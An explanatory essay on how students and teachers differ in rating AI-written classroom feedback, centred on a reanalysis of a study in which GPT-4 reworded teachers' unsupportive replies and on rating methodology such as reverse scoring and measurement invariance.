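# Why students and teachers judge the same AI-written reply differently, and what to do about it when rating models

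## What is being rated, by whom, and what counts as disagreement

A language model is a computer program that writes text in response to text. Students bring these programs their homework, half-finished essays and wrong answers, and schools and companies build tutoring tools on top of them. Anyone who builds or buys such a tool has to choose a model, and they often do so by asking people to rate what different models write. The text being rated is called the *reply*, and it may be written by a person or a model. Students, who would receive the reply, and teachers, who write such replies as part of their job, do not always rate it alike, so the choice of model can depend on who does the rating.

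### From ratings to a ranking of models

The two main rating formats are pointwise scoring, where a rater gives each reply a number, and pairwise comparison, where a rater picks the better of two replies to the same message. Some projects collect both. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had paid annotators rate the quality of single replies from 1 to 5 and mark strong or weak preferences between two replies to the same query. Careful studies hide anything that might sway raters. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators scored the same 100 responses without knowing which model had written each one or how the other annotators had judged it.

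Pointwise scores need only averaging. A pile of pairwise choices takes more work, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives every system a strength and treats the chance that system *i* beats system *j* as

s_i / (s_i + s_j).

A system with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares speech systems for Indian languages, fitted this model, then refitted it to 500 resamples of the choices to see how much the strengths varied. It ranked one system strictly above another only where the first system's 95% confidence interval lay entirely above the second's.

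The basic formula does not record who made each choice. It produces the students' ranking when applied only to students' choices, but combining students' and teachers' choices produces a blended ranking that may match neither group's.

Rating replies only for correctness leaves many pairs tied. Suppose a twelve-year-old adds 3/4 and 1/2 and gets 4/6. One model replies, "Wrong. You can't add the bottoms. Do it again." Another replies, "You added the tops and the bottoms. What happens if you turn both fractions into quarters first?" Both replies identify the same error and say nothing false, so they would get the same score for mathematical accuracy. But the child may keep working after one and stop after the other.

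Some evaluations therefore rate style separately. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), annotators compared a model's turn in a conversation with a reference turn, using five points for content and three levels for style. This still treats style as a property of the text. *Mistakes Help Us Grow* (Handa, Clapper and colleagues, 2023), which showed classroom replies to both teachers and students, observes that evaluations of machine-written text tend to rate its quality and not its impact on the recipient. When impact is being rated, it matters a good deal who the raters are.

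### Who does the rating

A *recipient* is a rater from the group the reply addresses, such as a student or a patient. Nobody is better placed to report how a reply strikes a person in that position. A thirteen-year-old who finds a sentence humiliating is reporting a reaction, which a teacher can't correct. But the student may be unable to tell whether the explanation is sound, and doesn't know how a term of such replies would affect a class. In most rating studies, recipients also have to imagine that the reply is addressed to them, because someone else made the mistake in the example.

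A rater can be a student without being a recipient. For *EstLLM* (2026), 74 computer science undergraduates each compared 24 pairs of replies for course credit to help measure how well several models handle Estonian. They were not reacting to feedback on their own work.

A *professional* is a rater from the group that normally gives such replies, such as a teacher or a doctor. Teachers can catch a wrong explanation, and they have watched many students take correction well or badly. But a professional still has to predict how the person receiving the reply will feel. Handa and colleagues worded their questions to match, asking students to rate whether they themselves would feel embarrassed in the teacher's class and teachers to rate whether students there probably would.

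Much of the published work relies on paid *crowd workers* rather than students or teachers. These are people who sign up on a platform such as Prolific and complete short tasks for money. The 428 workers who rated screen designs for *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) earned $16 an hour. All were native English speakers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree, a job and more than 1,000 earlier tasks behind them. Ratings from such workers can show how a reply reads to an educated adult who uses chatbots regularly, which suits some products but not a mathematics tutor for children. Three workers judged each pair of designs, and the majority decided. Majority voting is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it also discards sincere disagreement. If two raters find a reply harmless and the third finds it humiliating, the reply is recorded as harmless.

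An *automated judge* is a language model that scores other models' replies in place of people. It is cheap and fast, but it has no experience of school. Its scores are useful as a measure of human reactions only to the extent that someone has checked them against human judgments, and that check is limited by who took part. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), one volunteer each for English, Korean and Chinese compared roughly 100 pairs of replies that the judge had also compared. A check like this can show whether the judge agrees with those three people, but not whether its scores would be closer to students' or teachers' when the two groups disagree.

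### Warmth, respect and shame

*Warmth* is the friendliness and goodwill a reader attributes to the speaker. A student might hear it in "I'm glad you brought this one to me." In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick use the word for traits that bear on perceived intentions, such as friendliness, helpfulness and sincerity, and distinguish it from competence, which covers perceived ability. A warmth rating therefore reflects what the reader thinks the speaker intends, and readers can attribute good intentions to a program whether or not it has any.

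Classroom researchers study nearly the same quality under the name Communion. *A Knowledge Base for Teachers on Teacher-Student Relationships* (Wubbels, 2017) describes a questionnaire on which students report how they see their teacher, while teachers report how they see themselves and their ideal teacher. Because the teachers are describing themselves, their answers are a poor guide to how they would rate a reply that somebody else wrote.

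*Respect* is a person's sense that the speaker takes their dignity and ability seriously. A classroom example is "You know enough to find the slip yourself; which step would you check?" Yeager, Dahl and Dweck (2018), in *Why Interventions to Influence Adolescent Behavior Often Fail but Could Succeed*, write that people feel respected when others treat them as competent, able to make their own choices and potentially valuable to the group.

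"Respect" has several meanings, and a badly worded question can easily measure the wrong one. When Fiske and colleagues pair respect with competence, they mean the respect a reader feels for a capable speaker, not the respect a speaker shows a reader. A student can respect a brilliant tutor who plainly does not respect the student. Respect also differs from praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) sets out the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, which is thinking highly of someone, and recognition respect, which is giving due weight to some fact about them, such as their being a person, when deciding how to act. A student who writes 4/6 has not earned praise for the sum but is still owed recognition respect.

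*Shame* is the sense of being diminished in others' eyes. "Everyone else got this one in a minute" is likely to produce it. Psychologists disagree about what causes shame. Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023), in *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, defend the information threat theory, which says that shame depends on a person's estimate of how others value them. Under the rival attributional theory, it depends on how the person judges their own shortcomings. The dispute matters somewhat for AI tutors because students often read the replies alone. Privacy offers little protection if the attributional theory is right, but if shame depends on other people's opinions, it matters a good deal whether the student expects anyone else to find out.

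*The Influence of Negative Feedback and Social Rank*, a study of children aged 8 to 13, distinguishes guilt from shame by emphasis: "I did *that* wrong" is guilt, and "*I* did that wrong" is shame. A reply that criticises the child instead of the working invites shame rather than guilt, which is milder.

Embarrassment is harder to distinguish from shame. *Guilt, shame, and embarrassment* (Giorgetta, Strappini and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research in which embarrassment is less intense than shame, comes on suddenly, often follows something trivial or funny, and concerns how one came across more than what one is. It also needs an observer, real or imagined. Penn State's *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions* gives the example of tripping down the dormitory stairs while other students stare. A pupil who misreads a word aloud and laughs along with the class is embarrassed, but one who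 comes away believing the class now thinks them stupid is ashamed.

People often don't separate shame from embarrassment in everyday speech, and some languages barely distinguish them. Giorgetta and colleagues cite work on the Spanish word *vergüenza*, which covers both. Questionnaires mix them too. One of the six shame statements in the student questionnaire from *Achievement Emotions Questionnaire* (Pekrun, Perry and colleagues, 2022) is "My poor performance embarrasses me." Handa and colleagues used a single shame item, about feeling embarrassed after getting a problem wrong on the board in front of classmates. A high "shame" score on such an item could reflect embarrassment that passes before class ends or a lasting belief that one is stupid. It is safest to read the score literally, as expected embarrassment.

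### Agreement scales and reverse scoring

Researchers measure most of these qualities with an agreement scale, on which raters choose how far they agree with a statement. Handa and colleagues used six options: strongly disagree (1), disagree (2), mostly disagree (3), mostly agree (4), agree (5) and strongly agree (6). There is no midpoint, so every rater has to lean one way. Averaging the answers treats all the steps as equal for convenience, but moving from 3 to 4 changes disagreement to agreement, while moving from 5 to 6 only strengthens agreement.

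A 5 is good news on the statement "In this class, the teacher would treat me with respect." On the statement about embarrassment at the board, a 5 is bad news. Researchers who want every number to point the same way reverse the scores on items of the second sort. Hanover College's *The Concept of Reverse Scoring* gives the rule as the maximum plus one, minus the score, so on a scale from 1 to 6 a 5 becomes 7 − 5 = 2. That version works only for scales that start at 1. On the scale from 0 to 3 in Allegheny College's *Scale Composites Reverse Coding Calculating Reliability* (2021), the reversed score is 3 minus the original. Both are cases of one formula:

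reversed score = highest option + lowest option − original score.

Reversing a scale changes the direction of a comparison but not its size. If one reply averages 2.0 for expected embarrassment and another averages 4.0, the reversed averages are 5.0 and 3.0, still two points apart. If students and teachers agreed perfectly, an analyst who reversed only the teachers' answers would conclude that the groups held opposite opinions. Published tables differ in which items they reverse. Handa and colleagues reversed their two items on whether the teacher seems to think ability is fixed, but not the shame item, so a low shame score is better in their figures.

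Questionnaire designers often include reversed statements to catch people who agree with everything. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this helps. Elek et al. (2025) report that there is still no consensus on such items, which they attribute to a neglect of linguistics.

### Three ways to disagree

Suppose students and teachers both rate two replies, A and B, for respect on the scale from 1 to 6. The averages below are invented. Only the teachers' scores change from row to row.

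| Kind of disagreement | Students: A | Students: B | Students' gap (B − A) | Teachers: A | Teachers: B | Teachers' gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in level | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | +1.0 |
| Difference in effect | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 | +0.2 |
| Difference in ranking | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 | −0.4 |

A *difference in level* means one group scores all replies higher than the other group does, by about the same amount. The teachers in the top row score both replies 0.8 lower, and the 0.8 cancels when one reply's score is subtracted from the other's. A *difference in effect* means the groups agree which reply is better but not by how much. The teachers in the middle row also prefer B, but only slightly. A *difference in ranking* means the groups disagree about which reply is better.

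When the same raters score both replies and the higher average wins, students and teachers get different winners only if their average scores rank the replies differently. If one group scores both replies lower by the same amount, the gap between its averages does not change. If the gap is smaller in one group but the same reply scores higher, the winner is still the same.

A difference in level between the two groups' ratings matters more for other decisions. If a school accepts only replies that average at least 4.5, then in the top row B would pass on the students' ratings, but neither reply would pass on the teachers'. If the model behind B costs twice as much, a gain of a full point might justify the expense where a gain of 0.2 would not. And if different mixes of students and teachers rate the two replies, one reply can score higher even though no one prefers it. Say every student gives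 both replies a 5 and every teacher gives both a 4. If students make up eight of A's ten raters but only two of B's, A averages 4.8 and B averages 4.2.

The rating format decides which of these disagreements a study can detect. A choice between only A and B hides any difference in how harshly people rate, since a harsh rater and a generous one who prefer the same reply tick the same box. The raters in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* could also answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad", which records some of that difference. When ties are allowed, a group that sees only a small gap may call a tie where the other group names a winner, and a simple count of matching answers would record that as a conflict. *Who Pays More for Safety?* therefore adds a second count, limited to pairs where neither the judge nor the human called a tie, to isolate disagreement about the winner.

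Even a true reversal needs some caution, because averages depend partly on who happened to take part. Whether a teachers' gap of −0.4 is meaningful depends on the reliability of the ratings, which is the share of variation in a group's average scores that reflects differences between the replies rather than chance differences between raters. A reversal also applies to only one quality at a time, so students and teachers could rank two replies in opposite orders for warmth and in the same order for shame.

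## A study in which teachers and students rated the same classroom replies

Handa and colleagues asked 174 teachers and 1,006 students to rate classroom replies for respect and expected embarrassment. People wrote some of the replies, and GPT-4, released in 2023, wrote the rest. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the results are a poor guide to how today's models compare with teachers, but they are still useful for comparing teachers' ratings with students'.

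Handa's team wanted a tool to coach teachers, not a tutor for students. The tool would teach *growth-mindset supportive language*, which is wording that tells a learner that ability can be developed and mistakes are part of learning. Many teachers like the idea but struggle to put it into practice, and some believe that adding "I believe in you" is enough. Personal coaching is slow, with a typical round of observation and feedback taking several hours per teacher, according to *AI-enhanced coaching* by Hill, Malamut and colleagues. The team therefore tested whether a model could reword something unhelpful that a teacher had said.

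### Four versions of each reply

The replies came from real lessons in *The NCTE Transcripts* (Demszky and Hill, 2022), which covers 1,660 mathematics lessons in American grades 4 and 5 (about ages 9 to 11). The lessons were recorded from 2010 to 2013 with 317 teachers in four school districts. Two thirds of the students received free or reduced-price lunches.

Two experienced teachers with training in growth mindset read a random selection of these transcripts. They looked at moments when the teacher was responding to a mistake, introducing a task or reviewing one, and marked language they considered unsupportive. They stopped after finding 100 examples in eight transcripts. Handa and colleagues report a 22.8% rate of unsupportive language, which implies about 440 eligible utterances. The 100 originals are all replies the two teachers considered unsupportive, so they don't represent ordinary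 teaching.

The same two teachers reworded each original to produce the expert version. They also helped write a guide for the task. It advises teachers to thank students for their effort, treat worry as a sign of caring, ask what the student has tried, use words like "we" and "us", offer hope of improvement and leave the student some choice. It also warns against telling students directly that they are wrong.

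The researchers gave GPT-4 this guide as standing instructions, along with a short description of the lesson, the two utterances before the teacher's reply and a request to revise the reply. The expert teachers had seen the whole preceding conversation, but it was too long for GPT-4 to process. GPT-4's first attempt became the third version. To get the fourth, the researchers used self-critique, in which a model revises its own answer, by adding the instruction "Make the previous response more mindset supportive." They stopped after one round because further rounds either changed little or made the replies formulaic. They had also tried showing GPT-4 sample rewordings, but it copied details that had nothing to do with the lesson.

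One class was using a ruler as a number line. The teacher asked how many lines there were between zero and a half, and a student answered four. In the original reply, the teacher told the student to point to the lines and then repeated the question. The expert version starts with "Thanks for sharing! How did you get four?" and suggests pointing to the lines on the ruler. GPT-4's first attempt includes thanks for participating, the words "it's great that you are trying to figure this out" and a request to see where the lines are. Its revision after self-critique opens with "I appreciate your effort in answering the question" and continues with "Let's collaborate and take a closer look at the number line."

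All four replies send the student back to the ruler, and only the expert version asks how the student arrived at four. They otherwise differ mostly in thanks, encouragement and length. In another conversation, the original reply is just "No", while the version after self-critique is 66 words long. The originals were also spoken, so "Point to them" may have sounded friendly in the room, but raters saw only the words, next to written replies. A higher rating for a reworded reply could therefore reflect its politeness, length or polish as much as anything it conveys about ability.

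### The raters and their questions

The students were 13 to 15 years old, because the survey company Dynata could not recruit anyone younger. They were several years older than the children in the transcripts, so they were imagining themselves in a class they had already finished. Of the teachers, 158 came from Prolific, and the paper does not explain how the researchers checked their occupation. The other 16 were alumni of the Hollyhock Fellowship, a selective two-year training programme that the two expert teachers had also completed.

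Each rater read four excerpts one at a time, one for each version, in random order and generally from different conversations. The study didn't ask anyone to compare two versions of the same reply. Students were told that the excerpts were things four mathematics teachers had said in class, and participants learned only at the end that AI had edited some of them. The ratings therefore measure how people judge a human teacher who talks this way, and a student might react differently to the same words from a chatbot.

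If everyone finished, the students supplied 4,024 sets of ratings and the teachers 696. Across 400 replies, that is about ten students per reply but fewer than two teachers. Averages over 100 replies can be reliable despite this imbalance, but a teacher score for any single reply is based on very few ratings.

| Measure | What students answered | What teachers answered |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | "I would feel embarrassed" after getting a problem wrong on the board in front of peers | Students "would probably feel embarrassed" in the same situation |
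| Respect | "the teacher would treat me with respect" | "the teacher would treat students with respect" |
| Perceived mindset | Whether the teacher seems to believe that only some students will grasp the hardest mathematics, and that students can't really change how good they are at it | The same two statements |
| Choice of work | An easy review or a hard challenge, for the same extra credit | Not asked |

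Nobody rated how warm or friendly the teacher seemed, though the guide's advice to thank and reassure students comes close to warmth.

The researchers adapted these items from *Efficiently exploring the causal role of contextual moderators* (Hecht, Dweck and colleagues, 2023). According to *Shifting the mindset culture to address global educational disparities*, those experiments varied what a hypothetical teacher told the class and which opportunities the teacher offered. In one version, the teacher promised to raise the final grade of anyone whose exam results improved during the term. Raters in the reply study had only one short excerpt from which to imagine what it would be like to make a mistake in a teacher's class, and their answers may not predict what students actually do.

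### The average ratings

The table gives the average for each version. Lower scores are better for shame, and higher scores are better for everything else. The last column is the change from the original to the version after self-critique.

| Measure | Raters | Original | Expert | GPT-4 | GPT-4 after self-critique | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | Teachers | 4.15 | 3.11 | 2.70 | 2.63 | −1.52 |
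| Shame | Students | 4.40 | 3.67 | 3.39 | 3.34 | −1.06 |
| Respect | Teachers | 3.77 | 4.73 | 5.03 | 5.19 | +1.42 |
| Respect | Students | 3.60 | 4.47 | 4.78 | 4.89 | +1.29 |
| Perceived growth mindset | Teachers | 3.42 | 4.38 | 4.69 | 4.80 | +1.38 |
| Perceived growth mindset | Students | 3.30 | 3.94 | 4.14 | 4.25 | +0.95 |
| Share choosing hard work | Students | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 | +0.17 |

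Teachers and students ranked the four versions in the same order on every measure both groups used. From worst to best, the order was the originals, the expert rewordings, GPT-4's first attempts and the versions after self-critique. Either group's averages would therefore lead to the same choice among the four.

The study's design made that agreement likely, though. Two teachers had picked the original replies for their poor quality, and all the rewordings followed a guide that those teachers had helped to write. Replies from two competing tutoring products would probably be much closer in quality. The closest comparison in this study is between the two GPT-4 versions, whose average shame ratings differ by only 0.07 among teachers and 0.05 among students.

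The groups did differ over how much the rewording helped, which is a difference in effect in the terms of the previous section. Students expected more embarrassment than teachers predicted for every version, and the gap widened from 0.25 for the originals to 0.56 for the expert version, 0.69 for GPT-4's first attempt and 0.71 after self-critique. From the originals to the self-critiqued version, average expected embarrassment fell by 1.06 among students, about 70% of the 1.52 fall among teachers. The proportion was similar at each step. The expert version lowered the average by 1.04 among teachers and 0.73 among students, and GPT-4's first attempt lowered it by a further 0.41 and 0.28. If the students' own answers are the standard, teachers in these data seem to consistently overestimate how much embarrassment a better reply would prevent.

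The gap was much smaller for respect, where the students' gain was about 91% of the teachers'. For perceived mindset, the students' gain was 69% of the teachers', almost the same as for shame. Both groups answered the same two mindset statements, so the difference in how the shame item was worded for each group can't be the only reason students' ratings moved less.

On the shame scale, which has a midpoint of 3.5, teachers gave the expert version an average of 3.11, leaning towards disagreeing that students would feel embarrassed, while students gave it 3.67, leaning towards agreeing. With a cut-off at the midpoint, the expert version would pass on the teachers' ratings and fail on the students'.

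Among students, even the best version averaged 3.34, not far below that line. Since 3 is the highest answer on the disagreeing side, at least a tenth of the students must have agreed to some extent that they would be embarrassed, and the true share was probably much larger. Ratings for respect were better throughout. The originals scored above 3.5 on respect with both groups, which suggests that raters could find a reply discouraging and still think the teacher respectful.

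Handa and colleagues consider the choice of extra-credit work the most important outcome for students. One in five students chose the hard assignment after reading an original reply, compared with more than one in three after reading a reply revised by self-critique. Most still chose the easy one. Teachers did not answer this question, so it can't be used to compare the two groups.

The headline result, that replies after self-critique were 24–85% better than the originals, combines two different measures. The 24% is the fall in students' ratings of shame, and the 85% is the rise in the share choosing hard work. Percentages also don't suit an agreement scale very well, because the scale has no true zero. If the options had run from 0 to 5, the same 1.06-point fall in shame would have been 31%. The ranges can also hide disagreement between raters. The 9–15% reduction in shame compared with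 the expert version was 9% in the students' ratings and 15% in the teachers'.

*Designing natural language processing tools for teachers* (Whitten, 2023), Stanford's own account of the research, describes the 174 teachers as students and presents the 24–85% gains as an improvement over teachers in general. Those gains were measured against utterances chosen for being unsupportive. Against the expert rewordings, the gains on the three agreement-scale measures were 8–15%.

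### How the researchers adjusted the averages

The averages in the table are adjusted for differences between raters. The researchers used the equation

y = β₀ + Dβ₁ + Bβ₂ + ε.

Here y is the rating, D contains the rater's gender, ethnicity and mother's education, and B contains the rater's answers to three statements about effort and whether intelligence can change. For teachers, D also includes whether they were recruited through Prolific. The βs are numbers estimated from the data, and ε is the part of the rating the equation doesn't explain. The researchers then used the equation to predict the rating that someone with average values of D and B would give.

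An adjustment like this guards against unequal mixes of raters across the versions, but it had little to correct here because every rater saw an example of all four. An equation of this kind, fitted by least squares, also always passes through the average of the data. For example, if half the raters have mothers with degrees and give an average of 4, while the other half give an average of 3, the prediction for a rater halfway between them is 3.5, which is also the plain average. The adjusted figures should therefore be almost identical to the raw ones, apart from the effect of skipped questions.

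The adjustment does not make the teachers comparable to the students either. Only teachers had a recruitment pool to account for, so the researchers evidently fitted the equation to each group separately, and each figure describes the average member of that group.

The results table has no standard errors, and neither the main text nor the appendix reports a test of whether shame fell reliably less for students than for teachers. Readers can't run that test from the published averages alone.

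### What changed in the wording

The researchers also compared the vocabulary of the four versions. For each word or short phrase, they divided its odds of appearing in one version by its odds of appearing in the other three, then divided the logarithm of that ratio by its standard error. This method pulls the scores of rare phrases towards zero, so a few chance appearances don't produce extreme scores. A score of 2 means that the logarithm is two standard errors above zero, in the direction of greater use in that version than in the rest.

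The most distinctive word in the originals was "guy", which scored 6.40, with "sit", "everybody" and "gonna" also near the top. Distinctive wording in the expert versions included "let's look", "great answer" and "toolbox". In GPT-4's first attempts, it included "let's work", which scored 7.08, and "working together". After self-critique, it included "let's collaborate" and "great effort".

The top phrase after self-critique was "teacher appreciate", at 6.72, which looks like a by-product of the method. The researchers removed common words such as "I" but apparently kept the speaker's label, so a teacher's line beginning "I appreciate" would have become "teacher appreciate". Three of the five examples of this version in the appendix begin with "I appreciate". Asking GPT-4 to be more supportive seems to have led it to use a stock opening.

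Handa and colleagues told GPT-4 that the class was an elementary one, but noticed that it still used more formal vocabulary than the teachers. They thought younger children might struggle with words like "collaborate" and advised against letting models talk to students without a teacher who could adapt the language. Their survey items would not have picked up this problem, and teenagers might not have noticed it. The vocabulary analysis was separate from the ratings, so it can't show which phrases students liked or which made them expect less embarrassment.

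### Ratings of individual replies

Teachers and students can agree on average and still disagree a lot about particular replies. The main text does not compare the groups reply by reply, but the appendix has scores for five of the 100 conversations. These are the raw averages for shame, with an asterisk marking each score that comes from a single teacher.

| Conversation | Raters | Original | Expert | GPT-4 | GPT-4 after self-critique |
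|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a triangle with two equal sides | Students | 5.09 | 3.00 | 3.27 | 3.44 |
| | Teachers | 4.50 | 3.00 | 4.00* | 4.00* |
| Counting lines on a ruler | Students | 4.17 | 4.20 | 2.50 | 4.10 |
| | Teachers | 4.00 | 3.00* | 3.50 | 2.33 |
| Sharing out a remainder of 15 | Students | 4.67 | 2.90 | 3.40 | 3.91 |
| | Teachers | 3.67 | 3.00* | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Placing a 2 in a division problem | Students | 5.00 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.60 |
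| | Teachers | 4.00* | 4.50 | 2.00 | 3.00* |
| Naming a triangle with a right angle | Students | 3.90 | 3.45 | 2.90 | 3.90 |
| | Teachers | 5.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

Students and teachers agreed on the least embarrassing reply only in the first conversation. In the ruler example, students expected much less embarrassment from GPT-4's first attempt than from the version after self-critique, and teachers predicted the opposite. The two groups also ranked those two replies in opposite orders for respect. In the conversation about placing a 2, students rated the expert version the least embarrassing of the four replies, while teachers rated it the most embarrassing.

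The remainder example suggests a possible reason. A child suggested "reducing" 15 leftover objects, when the teacher wanted the class to share them out among the existing groups. The expert version praises the child's word choice and drops the request to share the objects out. Students gave it the lowest shame score, perhaps because it told the child that the idea was good. Teachers preferred the version after self-critique, which credits the idea and then returns to the problem.

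These reversals are tentative because few teachers rated each reply. Six of the 20 replies had only one teacher rating, and averages such as 2.33 and 3.67 suggest that others had about three. The student scores are steadier but still uncertain. The two GPT-4 replies about the ruler make nearly the same request in nearly the same tone, yet their student averages differ by 1.6 points. About ten students read each reply, and the two groups were largely different, so a few easily embarrassed students in one group could account for much of that difference.

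Handa and colleagues also chose the five conversations because they were interesting, partly to show where GPT-4 did badly. In all five, students expected more embarrassment after self-critique than from the first attempt, but across the full set, self-critique made things very slightly better. The examples show that reversals occur in the recorded scores, but not how common they are.

The researchers' commentary on the last conversation is also wrong. They write that the version after self-critique did best on everything except shame, but in their own data both groups rated it last of the four for respect, at 4.0 among students and 3.0 among teachers. Its mindset scores were also poor, and it tied with the original for the worst shame score in both groups. So by both students' and teachers' ratings, the instruction to be more supportive backfired for this reply.

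Counting the reversals across all 100 conversations would require the scores for every reply. The team's code is public, but their ethics approval requires anyone who wants the survey data to sign a data-sharing agreement first. Even the complete data would have fewer than two teacher ratings per reply on average, so they would be more useful for comparing broad types of reply, such as those that correct the mistake openly and those that don't, than for finding the individual replies on which the groups disagree.

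### Other work by the same researchers

An earlier poster suggests that GPT-4's success depended partly on the guide. In *Are Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models (LLMs) Such As Gpt-3 and Lamda*, Clapper, JonesMitchell and colleagues (2023) had adolescents judge growth-mindset messages from teachers, untrained AI and trained AI. The adolescents saw less of a growth mindset in the untrained AI's messages than in the teachers' messages. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand studies (p < .001). Clapper and David Yeager worked on both the poster and the GPT-4 study.

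The abstract then reports no detectable difference (p = .191) between the human messages and those of the "untrained" AI. This contradicts the abstract's previous sentence, so the second "untrained" is probably a slip for "trained". The p-value does not establish that the trained AI was as good as the teachers, especially as the abstract omits the number of participants. Teachers wrote messages for this study but did not rate them, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed with the adolescents.

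Whitten describes a similar pattern in a tutoring project by two of Handa's co-authors, Dorottya Demszky and Rose Wang. Raters always scored mathematics teachers' feedback above a model's, although the model's scores rose considerably once teachers had labelled the student's mistake and suggested a strategy.

Demszky and Wang were also planning a coaching tool with Yeager in 2023. The team does not appear to have repeated the comparison between student and teacher ratings since then. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which Demszky co-wrote, instead examines whether feedback from language models reproduces teachers' known biases, such as giving minority students more praise and less substantive criticism.

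## Telling a real disagreement from noise and unequal questions

Teachers and students can hold the same view of a reply and still give it different scores. They may have answered different questions, used the scale differently or had different ideas about who wrote the reply. Average scores also differ by chance, particularly when few people rated each reply.

### Two questions that look like one

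When Handa and colleagues asked about embarrassment, students reported their own feelings, while teachers had to summarize a whole class in one number.

Even a teacher who knew exactly how each student would answer might not match the students' average. Suppose seven students in ten would answer 2 on the scale from 1 to 6 and the other three would answer 6, for an average of 3.2. Without misjudging any student, a teacher who takes "students" to mean the typical student would answer 2, while one who thinks three humiliated children are too many might answer 5.

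The teachers' version also adds the word "probably", so a teacher might agree strongly because mild embarrassment seems certain. A student who agrees strongly is more likely to mean that the embarrassment would be strong.

The two groups may also have had children of different ages in mind, because the teenage students answered for themselves and the teachers answered for the younger class in the excerpt. If teenagers are more easily embarrassed in front of classmates than ten-year-olds, that could explain the students' higher shame scores without either group being wrong.

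### Unequal use of the scale

A teacher who has marked thousands of pieces of work may keep a 6 for something exceptional, while a student gives a 6 to anything pleasant. Psychologists check for this kind of problem by testing *measurement invariance*, which means that a questionnaire works in the same way in each group. The usual method assumes that each answer depends on an underlying impression that nobody can observe directly:

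expected answer = intercept + loading × underlying impression.

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines the intercept as the expected answer from someone with an average impression. The loading is the effect of the impression on the answer.

Suppose students and teachers form identical impressions of two replies, 0 for reply A and 1 for reply B. Students have an intercept of 4.0 and a loading of 1.0, so they score the replies 4.0 and 5.0. If teachers have an intercept of 3.2 and the same loading, they give 3.2 and 4.2, which looks like a difference in level. If they instead have an intercept of 4.4 and a loading of 0.2, they give 4.4 and 4.6, which looks like a difference in effect. These scores match the first two rows of the table of disagreements in the opening section, even though both groups here have the same impressions of the replies.

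The scores in the table's last row, where teachers gave A 4.8 and B 4.4, would require a loading of −0.4, which means teachers would give lower marks for respect the more respectful they found the reply. Scale use is therefore a poor explanation for a reversed ranking. The question's wording could still cause a reversal if the groups understand it differently. For instance, students might take "respect" to mean being spoken to kindly, while teachers take it to mean being held to a high standard.

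Researchers test invariance in steps, checking that the same items belong together in both groups (configural invariance), then that the loadings are equal (metric invariance), then that the intercepts are also equal (scalar invariance). With metric invariance, according to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a one-unit rise in the underlying quality means the same thing in every group. An analyst can then compare the students' gap between two replies with the teachers' gap. Comparing the two groups' score levels also requires scalar invariance, under which people with the same underlying impression give the same answers regardless of group.

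Sometimes students and teachers who otherwise agree score one item differently, which psychologists call *differential item functioning*. For example, a questionnaire about respect might have three statements, including "This teacher would let me find my own mistake." An analyst could match students and teachers who gave the same answers to the other two. If the matched teachers still score this one lower, their scores probably also reflect something besides respect, such as a professional opinion about how much help to give. The difference is uniform if it is the same size for replies of every quality, and non-uniform if its size changes with quality.

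These tests need several items for each quality, but Handa's team used only one for shame and one for respect. Students' shame scores moved less than teachers' did. Either a lower loading among students or a real difference in effect would produce that pattern, and we can't tell which from a single item.

### Beliefs about who wrote the reply

In *AI, Expert or Peer?*, Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) gave 273 trainee teachers at a German university written feedback on a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson. Each trainee received one message chosen at random from 30, ten each by education experts, fellow students and ChatGPT-4. The trainees guessed who had written it, rated it on scales from 1 to 10 as if it were about their own work, and revised the goal. They recognised only 36% of the ChatGPT-4 messages, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

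Messages that the language model wrote averaged 7.52 for usefulness, and messages that trainees *believed* a language model had written averaged 5.87. These averages cover different sets of messages, so the gap of 1.65 doesn't measure the penalty for seeming to be a machine. The model's messages went to 85 people, and 76 people thought they had received one, but only 31 people were in both groups.

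A fairer comparison uses only the 85. Those who credited the message to a fellow student rated it 1.22 points more useful than those who recognised it as the model's (p = .015). Those who credited it to an expert rated it 1.00 point more useful, but this difference is less certain (p = .085). Across the whole sample, with message quality held constant, the difference in ratings between people who guessed the author wrong and those who guessed right (wrong minus right) was 1.82 points higher for the model's messages than for fellow students' (p = .007).

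Nobody assigned these beliefs at random, so they may have shaped the trainees' judgments or resulted from them. A trainee who found a message useless may have concluded that a machine wrote it. Jacobsen's team describes an earlier experiment in which Mertens and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning author labels to AI-written messages. Teachers rated messages labeled as AI-written as less credible, useful and fair, and 73% preferred the message labeled as a teacher's.

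Jacobsen and colleagues found that trainees adopted more of the suggestions when the feedback was of higher quality. Neither recognising the author nor rating the message highly made a detectable difference, although this analysis covered only 160 people. The survey did not measure warmth, respect or shame. The closest items covered feelings such as frustration, which showed no clear link with who wrote the feedback or whether the trainee guessed the author correctly.

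*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) came closer to measuring warmth. The researchers gave 27 computer science students two text-based tutoring sessions of about half an hour, one with a "human" tutor and one with an "AI" tutor. The same researcher played both. The students' median score for relatedness, which covers liking the tutor and feeling cared for, was 19 out of 24 with the human label and 16 with the AI label (p = .038). The difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing four scales. Median scores for feeling competent were the same under both labels.

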